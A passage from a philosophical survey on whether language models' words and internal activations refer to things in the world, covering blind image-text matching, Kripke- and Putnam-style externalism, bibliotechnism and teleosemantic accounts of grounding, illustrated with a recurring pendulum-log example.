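At least for broad categories, the blind matching results count against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained on unlinked text and photographs would be unable to answer questions about pictures. A model's text evidently contains enough structure to help someone match "cat" with pictures of cats. The captions make the test easier because people wrote them to describe photographs, while most text doesn't describe visible scenes. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

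Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, draw a stronger conclusion from a related experiment. They used labelled pairs to fit a rotation from a vision model's space to a language model's, then tested it on new concepts. For the best combinations of models, a correct name was among the 100 nearest of about 79,000 candidates in up to 64% of cases, compared with less than 1% for their baselines. They argue that the two kinds of model learn from independent data, so "the only common source of bias is the world" and the similarity must arise because both model the world. They also describe retrieving words for images as referential semantics.

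The first step is reasonable for vision models that learn without labels, although two of the three families the researchers tested had learned from human categories, and those two scored higher than the third. The second step is doubtful because the researchers fitted the rotation and the language model had no access to it. If an engineer matched the log model's states to the camera model's, the log model would go on predicting words as before. The engineer would be like someone who deciphers an ancient script and discovers what its words refer to, but does not make them refer to it.

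A match also connects words only to a vision model's states, so any doubt about what those states refer to applies to the words too. Still, the search can rule out a great many pairings among the words and pictures someone has chosen to compare, more than we might expect from the permutation argument.

Structure can narrow the candidates, but it can't identify the right match when the best-scoring one is wrong. Yin and colleagues found such cases when they tried their blind matching method on radiology images with captions and on molecules with written descriptions. The method did no better than chance on either. A rotation fitted to the true pairs did much better, but the method's objective gave a higher score to the wrong answer. More computing would not have fixed this, because the true pairing was not the one that best preserved the similarities.

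If words referred to whatever matched them best structurally, those radiology captions would be about the scans the blind method assigned to them, and the method would have made no mistake. We count it as a mistake because each caption came with a particular scan and describes that scan. Similarity can be good evidence of which caption belongs to which picture, as it is for everyday photographs, but the caption's history determines which match is correct.

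## Reference inherited through the history of words

Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head, a view called semantic externalism. If they are right, a language model's words might refer to things the model has never encountered, because people who had encountered those things wrote the text it learned from.

### Referring without knowing

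Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke argued against this view in *Naming and Necessity*, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* gives a similar example. A student named Luke has learned everything he knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from one short article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If "Peano" referred to whoever best fitted Luke's information, Luke's use of the name would refer to Gödel, and he would be right to write that Peano proved the theorem. But what he writes is false, because the name still refers to Peano when he uses it.

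On Kripke's account, someone first fixes a name's reference by pointing to its bearer or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A person who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him even if they cannot tell him from another physicist or remember who mentioned him. But someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Kripke therefore adds that people who receive a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Much of the dispute about language models concerns this condition.

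Putnam argued that words for kinds work similarly. In his thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different substance from H₂O that seems the same in every ordinary way. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

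Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" must refer to beeches and not to elms. The word's history and the experts to whom the speaker would defer determine this reference, since nothing in the speaker's beliefs distinguishes the two trees.

### From Luke to language models

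Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or like tracks that ants have left in the sand, by chance, in the shape of the same sentence. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, while the ants' tracks refer to nothing. The case for putting the model with Luke has four steps:

1. A word refers to a thing because a speech community's use of the word has the right historical connection to the thing. A speaker need not have met the thing, be able to recognise it, or have accurate beliefs about it.
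2. The text a language model learns from consists of words with such histories.
3. If the model belongs to the speech community, its own uses of the words continue those histories.
4. Models such as ChatGPT appear to belong, because they use language and respond to people in fairly ordinary ways.

This argument responds to the objection that a model receives only form. A model may be unable to work out from its text which person the name "Peano" leads back to, but Luke can't either, since he thinks it leads back to whoever proved the theorem. The argument also avoids the permutation problem, because the people who first used the name singled out Peano, so the model does not have to single him out from everything that fits the structure of its text.

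Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models belong to the speech community. Membership may require the ability to draw suitable inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", and models are good at connecting words with words. It may also require an intention to use words as the community does, which is harder to meet. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention can't be demanding, since small children refer to things without being able to think about speech communities, but they leave open whether a model could have even an undemanding one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which argues that a model's words mean nothing without the right intentions, replies that Kripke himself required an intention to defer.

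In their closing thought experiment, a man named Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. When Izzy writes about Peano, he seems to refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we naturally assume he means it. The case suggests that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it, but it does not show that a system without intentions can refer.

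### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, challenges the first step of the argument. An explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O should also explain why it does not refer to something else. The word's history explains why it does not refer to XYZ, because XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use it. But history alone does not explain why "water" does not refer to oxygen, because oxygen was present when somebody first named the liquid and whenever people used the word for H₂O.

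Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve the problem, because they use "water" flexibly even in their scientific work, where they might reserve the word for pure samples. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. Ostertag adds that ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right expert uses, and that explaining how they do so would probably bring back the beliefs and abilities that the simple historical account leaves out.

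This is the problem of the rabbit and its undetached parts again, and Ostertag seems right that a bare record of causes does not solve it. But the problem is about how people first fixed the reference of "water", which a language model does not have to do again. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, draws on a proposal that people introduce such words with a rule, which for "water" is roughly "the same liquid as the liquid in this sample". This excludes oxygen, which was part of the sample but not the liquid in it. The rule depends on what the people who introduced the word had in mind, but if it worked for them, Luke can use the word without knowing the rule.

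The question is therefore whether a model can inherit a reference that people have already fixed. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would prevent this if models could have the intentions Kripke describes, or if those intentions proved unnecessary.

### Training in place of an intention

Koch argues that such intentions are unnecessary, and assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states at all. The argument distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so in later uses it is enough that they do not intend to change the reference. When they first pick up a name, however, something must connect their future use to other people's past use. The intention to follow others makes this connection in people, and according to Koch, training makes it in a language model by causing the model to use words as they occur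 in the training text. Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch thinks a system that cannot produce such cases satisfies that purpose.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses text only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about people and places. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's own description of how it works. That is weak evidence because ChatGPT is repeating public accounts, but the description of next-word training is accurate enough.

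This does not necessarily break the chain. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches on a page, yet a photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) make this comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and add that the copy would still be about Shakespeare even if the page had blown into the machine by accident.

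A more serious difficulty for Koch is that training preserves patterns of words, which don't always determine what a name refers to. Suppose the training text mentions two scientists called Maria Silva, and the model writes a biography that combines the career of one with the childhood of the other. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar ambiguity in "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. They argue that the surrounding words, or the model's internal vector for "kiwi", can usually show which is meant. In the mixed biography, the surrounding words point to both women, and no intention settles which one is meant. But people also confuse namesakes, so this shows at most that some of a model's names have no definite referent.

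### Copying without joining

A photocopier can produce words that refer without belonging to a speech community, so a model might be able to as well. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea to defend bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on existing content but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When an author writes "Shakespeare", the word refers because the author used it to refer. The word in a printed copy refers derivatively, because of its causal connection to what the author wrote.

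Copying single words is not enough to produce a meaningful sentence. A program that picks words at random from its training text might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would be a copy, but the sentence would be no more a statement than the same marks blown into sand by the wind. If a program instead took sentences that people had written and replaced the names at random, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence would be false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of the original.

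Language models write new sentences without starting from an original in this way. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences are derivatively meaningful if the model produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible. A rough test is to imagine different training data. A model trained on English reliably produces English, but it would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

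This test also helps with an objection from Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024). They point out that models process tokens such as "motion" and "lessness", which are often not the words that have histories. But if the whole process reliably turns words into words, the size of the pieces in between should not matter.

Søgaard worries that causal connection is too easy to achieve. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be connected to the same text as a competent one, but it would be odd to say it understood. The intelligibility test partly answers this worry, since such a network would not write intelligible sentences. Derivative reference can also exist without any understanding, as the photocopier example shows.

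Suppose the observer pointed at the pendulum, named it "Hugo", and used the name throughout the log. The log model then prints "Hugo is at rest" while the pendulum is swinging. On this account, the sentence is false about that pendulum, because the model's "Hugo" descends from the observer's. A model trained on a computer program's statistically identical log could print the same sentence, but if the programmer had made up the name, that model's "Hugo" would not trace back to any pendulum.

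The two models could have identical weights. Søgaard calls it absurd that one of two identical models could understand language while the other did not. Søgaard's view is plausible if understanding is an ability, but less plausible for reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive identical automatic messages from their bank. One message is for the father and the other for the son because of the forms they filled in.

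### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy also object more generally, drawing on the internalist tradition in linguistics, that people, rather than words, refer to things. On their view, a word is more like an instruction to the mind's own systems for thinking, and a sentence connects first to a speaker's model of the world. If two men are hunting each other, for example, we can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. If both sentences described one event, that event would have to be both athletic and unathletic, so they conclude that the sentences reflect how people think rather than features of the event. An externalist could answer that there were two chases, one by each man.

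If words never refer, the words in Luke's message don't either, so this objection gives no special reason to doubt that a model's words refer. Baggio and Murphy separately argue that models lack the intentions and mental structures people use to refer. They compare a model to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games that speaks with the recorded voice of someone long dead and only seems to belong to a linguistic community.

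They still want to call a model's false statements false, so they suggest that its text can be about electrons even if the model cannot refer to electrons. But something has to make the text about electrons and not about something else, and their answer relies on what "electron" stands for in human language, which makes it very close to derivative reference.

Their point about scope is more damaging. A historical theory works most easily for names and words like "water". It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" and "now" are harder still, since they refer to a different place or time on each use. A chatbot that writes "here" cannot inherit a location from its training text. Koch extends the historical account to social kinds such as money, but not to words like these.

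### Designers, interpreters and Evans's theory

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that existing theories of reference are too closely tied to human speakers. They propose to keep the general pattern of an externalist theory and remove the features that apply only to humans. Koch tries this with Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it.

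Evans wanted to explain how names change their reference when nobody intends them to. Suppose a technician secretly replaces Hugo with another pendulum, and the observer goes on writing entries as before. On Kripke's account, "Hugo" still refers to the original pendulum, because nobody intended a change. On Evans's account, "Hugo" comes to refer to the replacement once that pendulum is the source of most of the information associated with the name. Evans thought of this information as beliefs, but for language models Koch substitutes statistical data about the words that occur around a name, and traces that data back to whatever caused the writers' information. On Koch's account, if most of the training log is about the replacement, the log model's "Hugo" refers to the replacement, even if the model has no beliefs.

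Cappelen and Dever also propose that, roughly, the right interpretation of an AI system's output is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a frog that has evolved to croak before rain, in a way that sounds like the English word "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but it is not an English word.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that ChatGPT's words refer because its designers built it to produce true answers to questions. A thermostat can likewise display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", without having intentions, because its designers built it to do so. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be strange if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything.

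This may not seem so strange to anyone who accepts that the two models of the pendulum log differ in reference. A greater problem is that a general intention to build a truthful system does not determine whom "Peano" refers to. An intention to build a system that uses names as English speakers do would determine it, but then the system's names would get their referents from English speakers, as on Koch's account.

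### A name for something new

A library can only pass on names that people have already given. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, the name cannot have inherited this reference from the training text.

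In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts before, because the picture did not exist. They call this the novel reference problem.

A defender of bibliotechnism could look for a human intention elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **People who gave feedback during training.** Models without such training also produce apparently meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the naming task well enough.
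- **Designers.** This leads back to the two teams who build the same model for different purposes.
- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the new name would seem to refer just as well.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option, but it has to avoid giving meaning to marks made by the wind and to the frog's croak.

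The new name could also refer to whoever fits the description around it, since the words in the description have inherited their own reference. This works less well for "Marion Starlight" because much of the description fits both Robespierre and Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. A human author could say which man the name was for, but with a model there may be no answer unless something in the model determines which man the name refers to.

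The keyboard picture and an example from the pendulum log are better cases for the description theory. Suppose a chatbot reads the log and writes, "Let's call the widest swing of the night Bertha." If one swing was the widest, the description picks it out, and anyone can check the chatbot's later statements about Bertha against the log. But on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If the chatbot has no such intention, its sentence might only look like it introduces a name, just as the ants' tracks only look like a statement.

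Lederman and Mahowald see two main responses. We could accept that models have intentions, which they take as some evidence for theories on which a system has intentions if those intentions explain its behaviour well. Or we could keep bibliotechnism and deny that the new names refer, which they have some sympathy for. The problem with the second response is that "Bertha came after midnight" seems to be the kind of sentence we could find to be false by checking the log.

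If the observer also starts calling the swing "Bertha", an ordinary human chain of reference begins, whether or not the chatbot's first use of the name referred to the swing. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes when people adopt what models write.

### From printed words to activations

For old names and many words for kinds, inheritance plausibly explains how a model's printed words could refer, and it does so by requiring very little of the model's internal states. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related criticism that externalist accounts do not explain what internal organisation would let an inherited reference guide a model's behaviour.

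Suppose two versions of the log model both print "Hugo is far left". One has an activation that follows the pendulum's angle, and the other relies on common sequences of phrases. If both learned from the observer's log, "Hugo" refers to the same pendulum in both printouts. We cannot determine from the name's history whether the first model's activation refers to anything.

Søgaard suggests that names more naturally get their reference from chains of communication, and concepts such as colours from internal world models. But a world model can give colour concepts their reference only if it is already about colours, and the history of colour words does not establish that it is.

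The activation has its own causal history, which runs back through the log and the observer's eyes to the pendulum. But nobody introduced it as a sign for the pendulum, and no speaker passed it on to another. Training produced it from random starting weights, and another training run might produce a different one. The camera model has no words from which its states could inherit a referent. If activations in either model refer to something, it must be because of another kind of history, such as what training selected them to do.

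## Reference acquired through selection in training

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. On the dominant account of biological function, a trait's function is what it did in the past that explains why it persists. Teleosemantics extends this idea to content, holding that a state represents what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. If the theory applies to neural networks, an activation could refer to a pendulum even though nobody introduced it as a sign for one.

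### Why a false alarm is false

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the first versions of the theory in the 1980s. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains it with the alarm calls of monkeys, using Millikan's terms. One monkey, the producer, gives a call, and other monkeys, the consumers, respond to it. The call means that the circumstances are ones in which the consumers' response would help them survive. If they respond by running up trees, and this helps only when a leopard is near, the call means that a leopard is near.

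Suppose nine calls out of ten are false alarms, set off by a deer or a shadow. If the call meant whatever tends to cause it, no call would ever be false, which is the frog's flies-or-bees problem again. On the teleosemantic account, the monkeys still respond to the call because climbing saved their ancestors' lives in the tenth case, so the other nine calls are errors. A signal that is usually wrong can still be worth having, because missing a leopard is far worse than climbing a tree unnecessarily.

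Saying that the call is "supposed to" indicate leopards describes the call's history of selection and doesn't imply that the monkeys have a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories treat the norms that come with functions as descriptive.

The same reasoning applies to the moth on the camera lens. In a network, the later layers are the consumers of a unit's activation. If training kept the camera model's angle unit because later layers used it to predict where the weight would be, and no moth appeared in the training video, then the unit makes an error when a moth sets it off. (The dark patch in the image remains a rival candidate, since the unit followed that throughout training too.)

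### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023 and published in final form in February 2026. The problem is whether the vectors inside a model trained on text are about anything beyond text, regardless of how people interpret them. The paper distinguishes at least five relations that researchers call "grounding".

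| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Pendulum" and the pendulum |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Pendulum" and a stored image of one |
| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words | "Pendulum", "swing" and "weight" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two observers agree that "pendulum" includes the rod |
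| Epistemic | A word and a store of knowledge | "Pendulum" and its entry in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. If we link the word "pendulum" to a stored image, other words or a database entry, we still have to explain what makes those things about a pendulum. Communicative grounding assumes that the speakers' representations already have content. The paper makes an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other words.

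Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding. A model's internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the first condition easy to meet. People who deal with the world write the training text, so both the text and the internal states a model forms from it carry information about the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet their thoughts still refer to it. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they acknowledge that language models differ substantially from biological organisms in depending entirely on such indirect links.

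### Whether gradient descent is selection

The second condition requires that training keep a state because of the information it carries. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, doesn't look much like evolution. It usually works on one network rather than a population of competitors, and nothing reproduces.

We can see what it does from a single weight. Suppose the log model has just read "moving" and must predict the next word. It computes its score for "right" partly by multiplying the activation a of some unit by a weight w. After each training example, the usual update is

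change in w = η(y − p)a,

where η is a small step size, p is the probability the network gave to "right", and y is 1 if the next word was "right" and 0 if it wasn't.

Suppose the unit's activation is 1 when the weight has just reached its leftmost point and 0 otherwise, and p is 0.3. If "right" follows in 90% of the cases where the unit is active, the average change in those cases is η(0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3), or 0.6η, so the connection's weight grows. If "right" follows in only 30% of them, the average change is zero. The connection becomes stronger because the unit carries information that the network's predictions did not yet reflect.

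Gradient descent seems to count as selection in the sense teleosemantic theories need. When an animal learns, its brain also strengthens some connections because of their effects, without any reproduction, and these theories usually count this as a source of functions. If we excluded gradient descent because it lacks a population, we would have to exclude much of what animals learn. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also argue, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that training meets the selection condition, one of five conditions they draw from different theories of representation.

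Some parts of a trained network have no function. If a unit's activation is always zero, gradient descent never changes the weight that multiplies it, so the weight keeps its random starting value. A probe can also recover information that no later layer uses, and training did not select the network for carrying that information.

A reader commenting on the Coelho Mollo and Millière post raises a different worry, that the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as one that holds a boiler at a fixed temperature, might also have content because engineers tune its settings until it behaves successfully. A defender can accept that they do, since the theory already gives content to very simple biological systems. The cases also differ, because the engineer decided in advance that one quantity in the controller would stand for the temperature error, while nobody decided what the unit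 in the log model would stand for.

The formula includes the next word but not the pendulum, so it leaves open the harder question of whether a model's states can refer to the pendulum. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's proximate function is to predict the next word, and that this function concerns only language. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions that concern the world, which it performs by predicting words.

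### Fine-tuning for accurate answers

Their main argument concerns the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.

Suppose the judges ask the log model where the weight was at 10:14:03, and prefer "eleven degrees left" to "eleven degrees right". An internal state that carries information about the pendulum's position makes the preferred answer more likely, so training strengthens that state's influence. Success depends on where the pendulum was, even though both answers may be equally plausible as English. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states acquire the function of tracking the world. A model can still get facts wrong, as a monkey can give a false alarm, because the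 function depends on why training kept the state, not on how often the state is accurate.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is relatively marginal and isn't why language models are impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content doesn't depend on producing impressive output, since simple organisms can have states with content. Their answer seems right, and fine-tuning has also become more central to what models can do since Grindrod wrote.

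However, the argument applies only to states that affect the rated answers. If judges rate answers about geography and medicine, their ratings give no new function to a state that affects only answers about pendulums. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this limit and restrict the claim to areas where the training emphasised accuracy.

### Pre-training in constrained domains

They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for reference on its own. People can describe each state of the world in many ways, so a network that works out the state first has less to learn than one that memorises what follows each description.

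Suppose the log records the pendulum's angle in whole degrees, from 20 left to 20 right, and its direction of motion. That gives 82 states, and the observer can word each one in 100 ways. A network that memorised continuations would need to store 8,200 of them, while one that first identified the state would need only 82 rules for what happens next, plus a way of reading the wordings. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour internal states that track the pendulum.

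Training doesn't always produce internal states that track the world accurately. Models trained on efficient taxi routes through Manhattan predicted legal turns almost perfectly, but when two routes ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, the models usually allowed different continuations after each. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board affects its predicted moves. They expect their argument to hold only in limited domains like Othello, where fixed rules determine which moves are legal.

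Othello works well for showing that a network tracks something behind the moves, but less well for showing reference to physical things. The list of moves completely determines the board position, so an internal state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list. A program can also generate the games without any physical discs or boards. The pendulum's actual angle, by contrast, could differ from the angle recorded in the log.

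They also suggest that a model can acquire functions temporarily, while it reads a prompt. Given a few examples that pair colour words with numerical colour values, a model can work out the task and complete new pairs. Some small transformers do this by running a procedure similar to gradient descent within their activations. But the weights don't change and the temporary states disappear when the conversation ends, so little persists that a history of selection could explain.

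### Facts or raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument. It argues that the activations of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings.

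The claim about beliefs is hard to dismiss. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers about the pendulum and are wrong about the facts in 50 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would satisfy them 950 times, while one that always gave the answer they believed would satisfy them every time. So when the raters are wrong, training rewards the answer they believe over the true one. By contrast, a frog that swallows a pellet instead of a fly gets no food from it, whatever anyone believes.

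One reply is that the raters' beliefs are mostly true because the raters observe the world, so the facts still explain most of the rewards indirectly. This reply needs a reason to say that the state is about the fact rather than the belief. Another reply is that training need not depend on opinions. An engineer could score the log model's answers with an accurate sensor on the pendulum's pivot, and the rewards would then depend on the pendulum without a human judgement in between.

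The ICML paper is also less sceptical than it may seem, because it disputes what language models' states are about, not whether they are about anything. A state that represents what people believe about the pendulum still represents something other than text. The paper also argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world, and even understand, without having states directed at the world.

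*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects more broadly that nothing guarantees that the model represents the world, since people can alter the training text and the ratings however they like. But teleosemantics does not need a guarantee, because on this view a state's function depends on what actually happened in training. If someone invented the pendulum log, states that training selected for predicting it have no function of tracking a pendulum. The fact that the log could have been forged is irrelevant if the observer wrote it honestly.

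### Borrowed standards and missing contact

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that training is genuine selection but asks what it selects for. For the frog, the world does the selecting, the frog's own needs set the standard, and the benefit is survival. A language model learns from text, human raters set the standard, and the benefit is acceptable language. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. The model receives from a rater only a number that makes similar text more or less likely.

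A state can apparently have content even when its standard of correctness comes from someone else. A trainer who teaches a dog to find explosives hides the sample, decides which responses are right and gives the treats. The dog has no use for explosives, but its response to the smell still seems to represent them as much as the frog's response represents flies. It also does not matter that a model's reward is only a number, since natural selection provides even less information about flies, namely which frogs left offspring.

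Cojocariu's second objection is stronger, because the dog does smell the explosives. The frog's detector, likewise, stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's states, but those states do not change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu calls this "causal ancestry" as opposed to "causal coupling", and imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written on Mars.

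The Mars case shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states refer to nothing. A settler's memory of rain on Earth doesn't change with the weather on Mars either, and it is still about rain. Teleosemantics was supposed to let a state be about something it isn't currently tracking. Cojocariu could answer that the settler once stood in the rain and the model never did, but a child born on Mars could learn about rain from books. The remaining question is whether someone can learn everything that way.

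### Harnad on direct grounding

Harnad says no in *Vector Grounding?*, his 2023 reply to the first version of the paper. He distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to, as most people can with apples. Other words can be grounded indirectly through definitions, as "zebra" can be through "horse" and "stripes". Harnad and colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the other words in a dictionary.

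This also explains how blind people can learn about colour from others' descriptions, which they connect to words that their own experience has already grounded. On this view, the comparison with uranium fails because someone who has never seen uranium has still handled metal and felt heat, whereas the log model has no such experience.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding only connects some representations in a system to others. This is a good objection to a theory that connects representations only to stored images, but it is less effective against Harnad's version, in which the connection is an ability to pick out actual objects, such as apples.

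The two sides are also asking somewhat different questions. Harnad asks when words mean something *to* the system that uses them, and writes that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when a state is about something, which they think can be true of a group of neurons that responds to edges and understands nothing. A network could therefore meet their standard without meeting Harnad's. The two sides still disagree about whether information that comes entirely through other people's words can be enough. The uranium example can't settle this, because every human example starts with someone who has handled something.

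### Cameras, bodies and agents

Giving a model images does not by itself satisfy the selection condition. CLIP, for instance, learned to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to the things in the pictures, because training rewarded only correct matches. They conclude that a model trained only on text can be a better candidate for reference than one that receives images.

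The camera model has the coupling that Cojocariu asks for, because its angle unit stops changing when the pendulum stops. But it learned only to predict pixels, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space. The best argument that the camera model does so is the one they make for Othello-GPT, that in such a simple world tracking the hidden state is the most efficient way to predict the next observation. Cojocariu would still reject this argument, because on that view grounding requires an organism's own successive encounters with things that matter to it, and training on large batches of images doesn't provide them.

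Giving a language model a robot body does not automatically help its internal states acquire reference. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model broke instructions into simple steps and separate software carried them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements gave the model's states no new functions.

Newer robot models are better candidates for reference acquired this way. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series train on combinations of images, language, and records of the robot's position and actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about the intended result. How directly real-world results shape those states depends on the training. A model that learns to copy recorded demonstrations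 gets its standard of success from the demonstrators, much as a chatbot gets one from its raters. If a model instead learns from whether its own attempts succeed, dropping a cup counts against it without a person having to rate the attempt.

It is less clear what has representational content in an agent, which combines a language model with tools and memory. Suppose an agent answers questions about the pendulum by calling the log model, saving the result in a file and running a calculation. The representation of the angle might belong to the language model, the file, or the whole system as it runs over several minutes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

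They also warn that a network's content may not match human concepts. In the two-pendulum world, training could select a unit because it tracks the sum of the two angles, a quantity the observer has no word for. It would then be a mistake to ask which pendulum the unit refers to.

### Copies and coincidences

Any theory that bases content on history has to account for duplicates that lack that history. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a human. Teleosemantics implies that Swampman's states have no content, because they have no history of selection. Many philosophers find this hard to believe because Swampman behaves like a human, laughing when tickled, as *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out.

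Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a Swamp LLM, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. They accept that its states refer to nothing, even though it would give the same answers as the trained network. They argue that without a training history, nothing makes its outputs successes or failures. Even brief training would begin to give its states functions.

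They also consider a network that was trained only to predict text but happens to have the same weights as a fine-tuned chatbot. Its states would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content that the chatbot's states gained from fine-tuning.

When an engineer copies the camera model's weights to another computer, the copied weights have their values because training selected those values in the original. The copied unit therefore keeps its function, and with it whatever content it had. Biological functions survive copying in the same way, since a newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood before natural selection has acted on that particular heart. If engineers later train the original and the copy differently, their functions can diverge.

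Copying does show a limit to what selection can determine. Suppose the engineer points the copied model's camera at a second, identical pendulum. The laboratory had only one pendulum throughout training, so the unit helped both by following that particular pendulum and by following whichever pendulum was in front of the camera. Both descriptions explain equally well why training kept the unit.

The frog's detector suggests the more general reading, since its function is to indicate whatever fly is in front of the frog, not a particular ancestral fly. On that reading, the copied unit represents the second pendulum correctly. But its function was then never to indicate the first pendulum in particular, whereas the observer referred to that particular pendulum by naming it "Hugo".

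## Which link in the causal chain a state is about

The pendulum affects the camera model's angle unit only through a chain of causes. Light from the weight forms a dark patch on the camera's sensor, the sensor turns the patch into numbers, and the network computes the unit's activation from those numbers. In the log model, the chain runs from the pendulum to the observer's belief about it, to the words the observer writes, and then to an activation. A state that tracks the pendulum therefore also tracks everything in between, and a theory of reference has to explain why the state is about the pendulum and not the patch or the words.

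### Correlation favours the nearest link

Philosophers call this the distality problem. In Garson's example from *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, cows reliably cause a certain state in a person's brain, but so do cow-shaped impressions on the retina.

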